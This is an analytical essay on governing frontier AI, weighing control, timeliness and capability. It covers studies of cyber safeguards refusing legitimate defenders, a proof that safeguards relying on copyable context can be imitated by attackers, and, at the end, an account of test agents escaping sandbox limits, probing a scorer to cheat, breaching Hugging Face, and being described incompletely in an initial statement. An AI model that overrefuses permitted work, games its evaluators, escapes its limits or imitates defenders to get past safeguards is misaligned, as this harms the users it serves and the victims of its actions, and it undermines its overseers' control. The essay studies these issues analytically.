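# Trade-offs among control, speed of outcomes and capability in frontier AI governance

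## The three goals and the claim that they conflict

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and technical measures that determine who may build and use the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier models), and on what terms. Governments make some of these decisions, while developers decide when to release a model, whom to offer it to and which requests it should refuse.

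People who decide how to govern frontier AI generally want control over who uses a model and what it does, benefits that arrive in time to matter, and high capability. A common claim is that they cannot have all three in full. The claim is especially pointed in cybersecurity, where a limit strict enough to stop attackers may also deprive defenders (the software maintainers, incident responders and others who protect systems and people from attack) of capabilities they need. Writers often call this kind of three-way conflict a trilemma, but it is still a hypothesis that these three goals form one. A single workable policy that did best on all three would refute it.

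### What each goal means

Control covers two powers. Control of access is the power to decide who may build or use a model. It is meant to prevent misuse, which is harm that a person does with a model's help. Control of behaviour is the power to keep a model within its instructions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes security, access restrictions and monitoring against misuse, to keep dangerous capabilities away from hostile users. It proposes better training against misalignment, where the model's own aims are wrong, and system-level measures to limit the damage if that training fails.

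A developer can control who uses a model without controlling what the model does, and the reverse is also true. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got past network restrictions and compromised parts of another company's systems, with no human directing the individual steps. Keeping outsiders away from those models would not have prevented this. Conversely, a perfectly obedient model would be useful to a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a malicious user also needs a system that follows instructions. They are discussing a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work,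 and they call the tension a context-dependent trade-off that needs empirical study, not a provable dilemma. Still, "more control" is an ambiguous request, because more of one kind can mean less of the other.

Control also depends on timing. Rosenbacke and colleagues count a power as control only if identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while intervention can still change the outcome. They distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control means the system can be stopped. Institutional control means somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it, so an off switch that no one is allowed to press provides only technical control.

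Developers control access mostly through safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. These include training the model to refuse and using classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers. Such safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, then run and alter them without the developer's permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of risk after release as irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes this irreversibility as the lack of an "undo button".

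Timely outcomes are benefits that arrive before they lose their value. The standard example is fixing a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw that has no fix because the maintainer does not yet know about it. If a model finds the flaw on Monday and a fix reaches users on Friday, the fix is very valuable, provided that no attacker exploited the flaw in between. The goal is speed relative to a deadline, so a week's delay may make no difference to a ten-year project but remove all the benefit of a response to an ongoing breach.

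Capability is what a model can do. Usable capability is what a given user can get from it once safeguards apply, which can be much less. A maintainer whose request is refused may get more help from a weaker model that answers. Capability can also increase after release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists three ways to raise it without changing the base model: more computation at the time of use, better software around the model, and access to restricted assets. A rule that caps only the model's own capability will not cover these gains.

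### The argument in premises

The case for conflict rests on three premises.

1. The capabilities that matter are dual-use: they serve protection and attack, often through the same answer.
2. Control works by excluding users or by adding checks that take time.
3. Benefits, defence included, need early and wide use of high capability.

A model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities can help attackers as readily as maintainers, so no policy for releasing it maximises control, speed of outcomes and capability together. The developer can weaken the skill for everyone, which reduces capability. It can exclude users or check them first, which slows outcomes because some maintainers get no help and others have to wait. Or it can release the model to everyone, which gives up control.

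The dual-use premise would be false if a model could give helpful answers that were not also useful for harm, such as a working repair that revealed nothing about the flaw to an attacker. The premise would also matter little if a safeguard could reliably distinguish the maintainer's request from the attacker's. A recent proof about context that anyone can copy is relevant to whether a safeguard could do this.

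A different way round the premise is to leave the model's intelligence alone and restrict what it may touch. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, decomposes an agent's competence, its power to affect the world, into three pathways:

$$\text{competence} = IKC + KC + C$$

Here $I$ is intelligence, $K$ is actionable knowledge and $C$ is control, meaning the set of actions that the agent itself can carry out, not the control that others have over it. Each runs from 0 to 1. Because $C$ appears in every term, an agent with no permissions has no impact however intelligent it is, and Luuk concludes that restricting permissions and secrets works better than limiting intelligence. But lowering $C$ reduces the agent's useful effects as well as its harmful ones, unless the task did not need the permissions that were withdrawn.

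Rosenbacke and colleagues state the core of the premise that control excludes or delays: "checking takes time". Luuk's simulations suggest that this delay affects more intelligent agents most. The simulated agents search for improvements by running tests, and a more intelligent agent wastes fewer of them. In a purely digital setting, the highly intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required authorisation, with a delay that intelligence could not shorten, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. Luuk counts this in favour of such checkpoints, since they slow a dangerous agent disproportionately. But a defender who relies on a fast system and meets the same checkpoint loses the same advantage. These results come from a stylised search problem that includes no real organisation, so the direction of the effect deserves more weight than its exact size.

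The premise would be false if some form of control needed neither exclusion nor delay. An automatic check that finishes in a fraction of a second comes close, and so do permission limits that an organisation sets before work begins. The premise could also fail if restricting access does not keep people out. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to downloadable models, without other measures, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. In that case, the restriction would burden defenders without giving anyone control.

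The premise about early and wide use could be wrong in the most ways. A few well-placed defenders might provide most of the protection, which is the assumption behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Last year's model might be good enough. Or the delay might have other causes. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues this in a June 2026 interview, which the Council republished as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. He says that liability, customer consent, internal politics and the building of data centres will slow adoption whatever the best model can do. If a hospital needs a year to approve a system, a three-week safety review that runs at the same time adds no delay. The argument is weaker for a lone maintainer with an unfixed flaw, who doesn't need a committee's approval.

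Even if all three premises hold, they establish only that some loss on at least one of the goals is unavoidable. They don't establish how large that loss is, which is what matters for policy.

### Impossibility and trade-off

Saying that no policy maximises all three goals (an impossibility claim) is different from saying that more of one goal means less of another (a trade-off claim). People infer one from the other, and the small example below shows why they should not. Its scores are invented and out of ten, with higher being better.

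| Policy | Control | Timely outcomes | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Serve a few vetted organisations | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Serve anyone, with fewer safeguards for verified defenders | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Serve anyone, with the same broad refusals for all | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Broad refusals for all score worse than verified access on all three goals. A government or company that chose them and defended the harm to maintainers as necessary for safety would therefore be mistaken. Each of the other three policies scores higher than any alternative on at least one goal. For example, moving from verified access to a few vetted organisations gains three points of control and two of capability but loses four of timeliness. Economists call such a set of options a Pareto frontier, meaning that moving from one option to another improves one goal only by worsening another.

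No policy in the table scores nine on all three goals, so none of them maximises all three. But the table lists only what people have thought of so far, and a fifth policy that scored nine on every goal would refute the claim that this is impossible. A policy that scored seven on every goal wouldn't refute it, but would still be a plain improvement on verified access. The impossibility claim is also weaker than its defenders usually admit, because it holds even if the best policy falls one point short on a single goal.

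The table's average scores also don't show who went without access. A bank among the few vetted organisations would give that policy far more than three for timeliness, while a small hospital without access might give it zero.

Where a trade-off is real, someone can try to estimate how much of one goal must be given up for another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this approach to a different trilemma, among technical feasibility, legal obligation and economic viability. It describes an organisation that chooses how much autonomy to give its AI agents for each class of action while trying to keep costs down. The law forbids autonomy for certain actions, and the number of human reviewers limits how many other actions can get a human check. Where the legal limit binds, the organisation pays a "shadow price", the saving it forgoes by complying. Where reviewers are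 short, it can hire more or accept some loss. The set-up does not involve an impossibility, and hiring more reviewers expands what the organisation can do.

### Other trilemmas with other corners

Several writers have proposed AI trilemmas, but almost no two use the same three goals. Sebastian Elbaum and Mallaby, both of the Council on Foreign Relations, published "The AI Trilemma" in *Foreign Affairs* in February 2026. Their goals in tension were national, economic and societal security. In the June interview, Mallaby instead described the same trilemma as staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and keeping innovation alive. He does not seem to think it is insoluble. He proposes a federal authority that would require frontier models to be tested before release, as aircraft and medicines are, and says the obstacle has been a lack of political will.

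In *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Mathias Risse of Harvard names three conditions for regulation that serves human rights: the reach to enforce rules, technological power, and a commitment to rights. He argues that China, the United States and the European Union each meet at most two. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the United Nations trade and development body, compares the same three powers in Social Europe's *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (2026). He finds that China gives up democratic accountability, the United States gives up public control of AI infrastructure, and Europe risks its technological relevance.

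The trilemmas have different corners because they assume different decision-makers. Elbaum and Mallaby write for an American policymaker responsible for a whole country. Risse and Fortunato compare political systems, so their corners are attributes of states. Control, timely outcomes and capability are goals for the narrower decision of whether to release, restrict or withdraw a particular model. A state could have complete control in Fortunato's sense, public authority over infrastructure, while a model still gave dangerous help to anyone who asked. Fortunato also measures the pace of development against rivals, whereas timeliness is measured against a deadline. Evidence for one of these trilemmas therefore does little to support another.

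Risse and Fortunato also stop short of calling the combination impossible. Risse says all three of his conditions could in principle hold together, but keeps the word "trilemma" because the present arrangement is stable and outside countries must choose among imperfect blocs. Fortunato asks whether the conflict is built into the technology or follows from choices about ownership and investment, and favours the second explanation. Three cases in which nobody has achieved all the goals together are weak evidence that it can't be done.

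### The case that control raises usable capability

So far control has appeared as a cost. The counter-claim is that good control lets people use more capability, because they dare to. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, gives it a mathematical form. A firm chooses how widely to deploy AI ($\alpha$) and how much to spend on security ($d$), and its profit is

$$\pi = (\theta+\mu)\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta - d$$

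The terms are, in order, the value of deployment, the cost of reorganising work around AI, the expected loss from a breach, and security spending. Here $\theta$ is capability, $\mu$ is the firm's readiness to use AI, and $\lambda$ measures the damage from a successful breach. Strong internal controls, such as separated data and narrow permissions, make $\lambda$ small.

The argument relies on the assumption that $\theta$ appears in the loss term. Choi supposes that firms with immature controls give more capable systems broader access and more authority, so a compromised system can do more harm. He uses this condition to define the cases he studies. He cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but grants that such surveys do not show that authority rises with capability.

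When $\lambda\theta$ exceeds 1, security spending becomes worthwhile and the firm's best level of deployment is

$$\alpha^* = \theta + \mu + 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}$$

If $\lambda$ is above 1, this produces what Choi calls a deployment paradox. The firm deploys less as capability rises towards $\theta = \lambda$, and deploys more only as capability rises past that point. With breach costs scaled from IBM's industry figures and $\mu$ set at 2, deployment in healthcare ($\lambda = 2$) falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2. In retail ($\lambda = 0.71$), it rises from 2.15 to 2.62 over the same range. The healthcare firm would reject the better system because the upgrade cuts its value from 1.13 to 0.50.

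Better controls would let the healthcare firm deploy more without any change to the model. If they halve $\lambda$ to 1, the same formulas put the firm's deployment at capability 2 at about 2.17, more than double the earlier value, and the upgrade becomes worth taking.

The result is theoretical, and Choi presents the figures as illustrations, not as estimates of what firms do. It holds only if greater capability brings wider authority. It also concerns a firm's control over its own systems, which is closer to control of behaviour than to a government's decision about who may have an AI model. In Choi's model, the attacker is passive and AI does not help with defence, so the equations cannot show whether restricting access weakens defenders.

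In the model, there is still a case for regulating firms with weak controls, because breaches also hurt customers and partners, and a firm that ignores their losses deploys more than is good for everyone. Under Choi's illustrative figure for that outside harm, a regulator that could only limit deployment would allow none in healthcare. He regards such limits as a fallback and prefers rules that reduce the damage from a breach, such as requirements for narrow permissions and separated data.

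Time re-enters the analysis through $\lambda$, which the baseline model takes as given. Choi explains that $\lambda$ reflects containment and permission structures that firms build over years and can overhaul quickly only at sharply rising cost. This may encourage a hospital that wants to use a frontier model safely next year, but it is less help to one under attack this week.

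## Why safeguards refuse defenders as well as attackers

A technician cleaning an infected server has to know how the malicious program survives a restart, and so does the person who writes it. If both type the same question into a chatbot, a safeguard that stops one will stop the other. Researchers have measured how often safeguards refuse people doing legitimate security work, and a mathematical result suggests that better classifiers alone can't fully prevent these refusals.

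### Refusals at a student defence competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges, each with one request and one answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all released in 2024. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, counted every refusal as a mistake because every request came from a sanctioned defensive exercise.

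To find refusals, they searched the answers for stock phrases: statements of inability, apologies, references to policy and warnings about misuse. An answer counted as a refusal if it was a flat no, a no with an explanation, or advice too general to act on.

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The refusal rate also varied by task, from 43.8% for system hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into) and 34.3% for malware analysis to zero for reading logs.

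The models refused students more often when they explained that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, the competition or the "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of requests that did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the claim may mark the request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that people trying to trick them often claim to be security researchers.

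### How far the competition figures hold up

The paper doesn't report how many requests fell into each task category. Its headline refusal rate for system hardening, 43.8%, could mean seven refusals in 16 requests or 70 in 160. The charts include confidence intervals, but readers need the count to weigh the figure. The categories are also rough, because a program assigned each request to the first category whose keywords matched. A question about hardening a server after a breach, for example, went under incident response.

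For the other comparisons, readers can work out approximate group sizes from the published rates. About 118 of the 2,390 requests contained an offensive term, and about 10 of those also claimed authorisation. Campbell and colleagues describe this last group's refusal rate of 50.0% as the highest in the dataset, but it represents only about five refusals. Two fewer would have brought the rate close to the 28.7% for requests with an offensive term and no claim of authorisation.

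By the same arithmetic, about 255 of the 291 refused requests contained no listed term, so vocabulary can't be the main cause. Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training classifiers to predict refusals. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only whether the request contained offensive terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. A general resemblance to harmful requests, which defensive work has by nature, seems to have triggered the refusals.

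Most of the comparisons are between different requests. The paper calls the requests with and without offensive terms "semantically equivalent", but students who wrote "payload" probably asked for different things than students who didn't. Similarly, someone who mentions permission may be asking for something that seems to require permission.

The rephrasing test comes closer to isolating the cause. Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite requests to remove the claim of authorisation while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is decent evidence that the claim itself caused some of the refusals. But the paper describes the rewritten requests as ones the models had refused, and it reports no control in which the models saw the original wording a second time. Models answer partly at random, so some refusals would have disappeared even without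 the rewriting.

In the only rewritten request that the paper prints, a student wanted a tool to try default passwords on every web application in a network, to train a team. That may well be legitimate at a competition, but it is an attack tool, and a model that did not readily help was not obviously making a mistake. Calling every request defensive because of where it was typed makes the error rate look more clear-cut than it is.

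The phrase search used to detect refusals also makes errors. Three of the paper's authors read 200 answers and judged 35% to be refusals, while the search had flagged 50%. The two methods agreed on 80% of answers. Together these figures imply that about 65 of the 100 flagged answers were real refusals and that the search missed about five among the other 100. Campbell and colleagues infer that their published rates are upper bounds, but this depends on how they drew the sample. They call it random, but 200 random answers from a dataset in which the search flagged 12.2% would include about 24 flagged answers, not 100. If they instead took half the sample from flagged answers and half from the rest, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel across the full dataset, and the corrected total is about 294 refusals instead of 291.

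The overall refusal rate may be about right while the rates for particular tasks are not. One of the search patterns was "potentially" followed by "harmful", "dangerous" or "malicious", so a complete and helpful analysis that described a file as "potentially malicious" would count as a refusal. This is a serious weakness because the study reports one of its highest refusal rates for malware analysis.

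The study's biggest gap is that it does not show whether refusals hurt the defence. Campbell and colleagues say in their methods section that they compute the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but neither the results nor the appendix reports it. This would have been the only direct test of defensive performance. Without it, the data do not distinguish a refusal that cost a student ten seconds of rewording from one that led to the loss of a server. Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals will do more harm when the user is an autonomous agent, which may fail silently where a person would rephrase, but they did not test agents.

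### Refusals by the models of 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so its behaviour is weak evidence about current systems. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 430 known vulnerabilities, most of them from real software. Each model received three separate requests per vulnerability: to find and explain the flaw in source code, to build a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write an exploit that uses the flaw to do damage.

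In the test, requests for analysis count as safe and requests for exploits count as risky. Proofs of concept fall in between, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how much work it would leave for an attacker. At level 1, the demonstration only crashes a program, and turning it into a weapon would take major new research. At level 4, an attacker only needs to change a detail such as a file path. Levels 1 and 2 count as safe and levels 3 and 4 as risky, which gives the test 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

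Five of the seven closed models (those the public can use only through their developer's service) refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the five. It answered all but five of the analysis requests but refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts judged safe. It behaved almost exactly like a rule that allows explanations and forbids demonstrations. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it denies maintainers the demonstrations they may need to check that a repair works.

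Hardly any model could tell low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, also from OpenAI, showed the largest difference in the expected direction, refusing 3.8% of lower-risk requests (6 of 157) and 12.8% of higher-risk ones (35 of 273). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused lower-risk requests more often than higher-risk ones, at 93.0% and 75.8%. The human experts also found the distinction hard. Any two of them gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, though they agreed on whether a request was safe 82.4% of the time.

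Among the closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from the provider's content filters or from an automatic switch to another model, rather than from the model doing the work. By contrast, the refusals that Campbell and colleagues detected in 2024 models were sentences in the models' own answers. The filters can also intervene late in a task, so a defender could lose a long stretch of work as well as an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had processed about 247,000 tokens (fragments of words) on average before a refusal.

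Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 37.6% of safe requests, the lowest rate, which implies that its safeguards intervened on roughly 209 of the 430 requests for simple analysis. But all but five of its refusals were cases where the service handed the task to the older Claude Opus 5, at which point Saebo and colleagues stopped the run and recorded a refusal. A real user would have received the older model's attempt and might have lost only a little usable capability, whereas a defender who gets no answer loses all of it.

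Each model had only one run, and the test used ordinary access, without the looser limits that some developers offer to verified users, so the exact percentages could shift. But five models refused all 157 lower-risk demonstrations, which is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that on cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. With Claude Opus 5 in July, Anthropic began allowing users at every level of access to search source code for vulnerabilities. It kept the block on searching compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software ships, because attackers do that more often. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected its classifiers to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on its more capable model, Claude Fable 5. That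 forecast includes justified interventions, so it doesn't measure how often legitimate requests are refused.

Progress has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, states that the Fable 5.1 classifiers will still block some harmless uses. They raise fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 did at launch but are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the new model has stronger cyber capabilities. It therefore accepted more refusals of legitimate users in exchange for control as capability rose. If the Opus 5 policy on source code also covers Opus 5.5, the results from Saebo and colleagues suggest that classifiers block many requests that the policy is meant to allow.

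### Why a safeguard cannot rely on context that anyone can copy

Some of these errors are ordinary engineering faults, and better classifiers will remove them. Wu, Zhu, Zhang and Yu (2026) argue in *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* that others will remain however good the classifier becomes.

A safeguard has to decide whether to answer before anyone has used the answer. It can rely only on the request, the user's stated purpose and the conversation so far, all of which an attacker can copy. Wu and colleagues prove that when attackers can copy this evidence, they can always get some minimum amount of help from any safeguard that still gives useful answers. They express the result as a trilemma for dual-use tasks, in which useful capability, reliable safety and open access cannot all coexist.

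A simplified version of the argument, which is not the authors' own derivation and uses invented numbers, needs three quantities.

- $q$ is usefulness: how much defenders get on average from the safeguard's answers to a dual-use request, from 0 (it refuses everyone) to 1 (everyone gets a full answer).
- $\rho$ is the smallest amount of help to an attacker that comes with each unit of usefulness to a defender. If some useful answer is worthless to attackers, $\rho$ is 0. If every useful answer helps both sides equally, it is 1.
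- $\Gamma(q)$ is the least help that an imitating attacker can get from any safeguard that keeps usefulness at $q$.

Take any safeguard with usefulness $q$, and suppose that an attacker copies a defender's request and context exactly. The safeguard has nothing with which to tell the two apart. It must therefore give both the same answer or, if it decides partly by chance, the same mix of answers. Those answers are worth $q$ to the defender, and every unit of that worth brings the attacker at least $\rho$. The attacker therefore gets at least $\rho$ times $q$. Nothing in the argument depends on how the safeguard works, so it applies to the best possible one as well:

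$$\Gamma(q) \ge \rho q$$

Suppose a user requests a proof of concept, and a full answer is worth 1 to a defender and 0.6 to an attacker. If the model can only give that answer or refuse, $\rho$ is 0.6. A safeguard that keeps usefulness to defenders at 0.9 then gives attackers at least 0.54. To hold attackers to 0.1, it would have to cut usefulness to defenders to about 0.17, which means refusing five defenders in six. A more intelligent classifier wouldn't change these figures, because the defender's and attacker's inputs are identical.

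A different kind of answer can change how much a response helps defenders and attackers. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests how models handle dual-use requests, found that answers that recast the request as a safer task and then dealt with that task concretely were unsafe far less often than direct answers. In the example, if a recast answer explains how to check whether a repair works, and is worth 0.8 to a defender and 0.16 to an attacker, $\rho$ is now only 0.2. Giving everyone this answer achieves a usefulness of 0.8 with a harm of 0.16.

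The recast answer also shows why the formula gives only a lower bound. To reach a usefulness of 0.9, the safeguard must give the full answer half the time, and attackers then get 0.38, well above $\rho q = 0.18$. The last gains in usefulness help attackers most, because those gains require the details that attackers most want.

### What a credential adds

A credential provides evidence that an attacker can't produce just by typing. Wu and colleagues require that it be hard to copy and that it predict what its holder will do with the answer. Suppose 80% of defenders hold a credential and 5% of attackers get one by theft or deceit. The table compares the possible safeguards, using the same values for the full and recast answers.

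| Safeguard | Usefulness to defenders | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer for everyone | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Full answer for nine requests in ten, at random | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Recast answer for everyone | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Full answer for credential holders, refusal for others | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Full answer for credential holders and half of the others | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Full answer for credential holders, recast answer for others | 0.96 | 0.18 |

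Restricting full answers to credential holders cuts the help to attackers from 0.60 to 0.03, and defenders as a group lose only a fifth of the usefulness. That loss falls entirely on the 20% without a credential, who get nothing and may well be lone maintainers and small organisations with nobody to vouch for them. Serving half of them through ordinary context raises the help to attackers to 0.32, because every attacker can then pose as an uncredentialled defender. Giving them the recast answer instead is more useful to defenders and helps attackers less.

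Even the best row leaves attackers with something. Wu and colleagues note that eliminating this minimum takes a stronger condition than lowering it. In the example, eliminating it would require that no attacker ever hold a credential and that everyone without one receive either a refusal or an answer useless to attackers. Predicting how someone will use an answer is the harder half of the requirement. A passport check is hard to fake and establishes identity, but an employee with a real passport and a real job can still misuse an answer.

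The trilemma that Wu and colleagues prove therefore differs from the conflict among control, timely outcomes and capability. A developer that controls access gives up open access, but their result doesn't involve time. Delay arises when somebody has to issue a credential. A defender who registered last year with a scheme such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber loses no time during an attack, while one who applies after discovering the intruder has to wait. The proof shows that open access can't be combined with safe, useful answers for dual-use tasks, but it doesn't show that verification has to be slow.

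### Whether a model should believe a claim of permission

Campbell and colleagues regard it as a failure that models distrust users who say they have permission, pointing out that authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable. A signed contract or a login tied to a job meets that standard, but the sentence "I'm on the blue team" does not. Attackers can type it as easily as defenders can, and they would if a model relaxed its limits for everyone who did.

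Saebo and colleagues put short statements of context in front of 50 of their tasks and tested five models. When the user claimed to be doing a lab assignment for a university course, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%, while its help with safe requests stayed the same, so the claim benefited only dishonest users. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the same claim cut its help with safe requests from 53.4% to 37.0%. The other three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, barely changed.

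The proof gives models a reason to ignore such statements, but not to count them against the user, as the 2024 models did and Opus 5.5 still appears to do. If models treated a claim of permission as a warning sign, attackers would soon stop making it, and the penalty would then fall on honest defenders who were only explaining themselves. Campbell and colleagues are right that something went wrong, but models should respond to an unsupported claim as GPT-6.1 Sol does, by giving it no weight.

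Their proposed remedy has the same problem. They want models to infer a user's intent from more of the conversation instead of from keywords. This would help innocent defenders whose questions merely sound alarming, and it would catch careless attackers. But Wu and colleagues include the interaction history among the things an attacker can imitate, and a patient attacker can spend twenty minutes behaving like a system administrator.

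Developers treat credulity as a fault. Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and Anthropic's September assessment lists this among the ways in which it is the worse model. Saebo and colleagues told their expert raters to ignore any stated purpose and consider only what the answer would let someone do next. Both choices are consistent with the proof, but they also mean that honest defenders with ordinary access cannot get past a safeguard by explaining their purpose and have to provide another kind of evidence.

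### Objections to the proof

The minimum applies to an attacker who imitates a defender perfectly, and many criminals are too lazy or unskilled to do that. A safeguard that stops only the careless ones still prevents harm, and the proof puts no limit on how much. The minimum also describes the help each imitator can get, regardless of how many imitators there are. If there is one attacker for every ten thousand defenders, a developer might reasonably accept a high level of help to each attacker for the defenders' sake, at least where a single successful attack would not be catastrophic. These are good objections to reading the result as proof that safeguards are useless. They are weaker where imitation is easy, and a few sentences about homework were enough to change GPT-5.6 Terra's response.

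Another objection is that attackers have other sources of help. The minimum counts everything an attacker gets from the model, including what they could have found elsewhere. Nearly a third of the tasks in CyberDualEval came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of working attacks. The three open-weight models in the test hardly ever refused, and they completed between 59% and 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. For work at that level, an attacker refused by a closed model only has to switch tools.

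This objection doesn't remove the inequality, but it changes what should follow from it. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, refusing prevents little harm, so the developer should lean towards answering. Defenders could switch tools too, as the responders to the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face did when closed models refused them, but an organisation limited to approved software can't switch as freely as a criminal can. The objection doesn't apply to abilities that only the newest restricted models have, because the attacker couldn't get that help elsewhere.

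The most promising way around the proof is to monitor what users do after they get an answer, because the proof assumes that the provider decides in advance. If a user asks for a demonstration and then asks how to run it against a hospital, the provider has evidence that no defender's context would contain, and can close the account or alert the hospital. For an attack that needs many requests over several days, monitoring could reduce the help attackers get to well below the minimum for a single answer.

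Monitoring works less well when an attacker needs only one answer. Saebo and colleagues found 12 runs in which the safeguards on Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra halted the work after the model had already produced a working demonstration or exploit. Closing the account at that point does not remove the attacker's copy, and the attacker can continue with another model where the provider cannot see. Losing an account also does not deter somebody who can open another one in a minute. The threat of closure matters only if the account is tied to an identity that is hard to replace, so monitoring also works best with hard-to-copy evidence such as a credential provides.

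## Refused responders in the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. When its security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, which had been testing them, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

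### How a capability test reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In its benchmark, ExploitGym, an agent receives a flawed program and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left out the classifiers that its public products use, in order to see the models' full ability. It intended most of the agents to work alone and all of them to stay off the open internet.

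Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. When agents could not pass honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. By 8 July some of them had a channel for leaving messages and a route to the internet.

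OpenAI later invited in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began on Saturday 11 July and had largely died down by the end of 13 July. (Timelines that start on 9 July include the agents' preparations on other services.)

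OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents spent most of their effort finding out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results. Some agents carried on after noting in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, while others declined to take part.

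Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff traced the activity to the breach the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July. OpenAI wrote in that first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is accurate but incomplete, because Hugging Face had disclosed the breach three days before the alert.

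### What the responders had to show a model

Hugging Face already used language models to sort its security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion. Working out what the intruder had done was harder. The responders had to separate real damage from decoys in a log of more than 17,000 events. They also had to establish the order of events, identify traces to look for on other machines, and list the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the intruder had touched.

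A model can't do this from a summary. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the responders had to submit large amounts of real attack commands, the code the attacker used, and traces of the channel through which it controlled the compromised machines. They first tried frontier models on commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this happened because the safeguards cannot distinguish a responder from an attacker.

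The proof about copyable context makes that explanation plausible, since anyone who holds an attack log can paste it into a chatbot and claim to be the victim. An intruder might well want to do this, because most of the logged actions had failed, and a model could sort the successes from the failures or list which stolen keys opened what. But an intruder would gain very little from other parts of the work, such as a chronology of its own actions or a list of the traces that defenders should search for. A filter that reacts to attack code in the input would block these harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, so a better filter could have let some of this work through, even if the proof rules out a perfect one.

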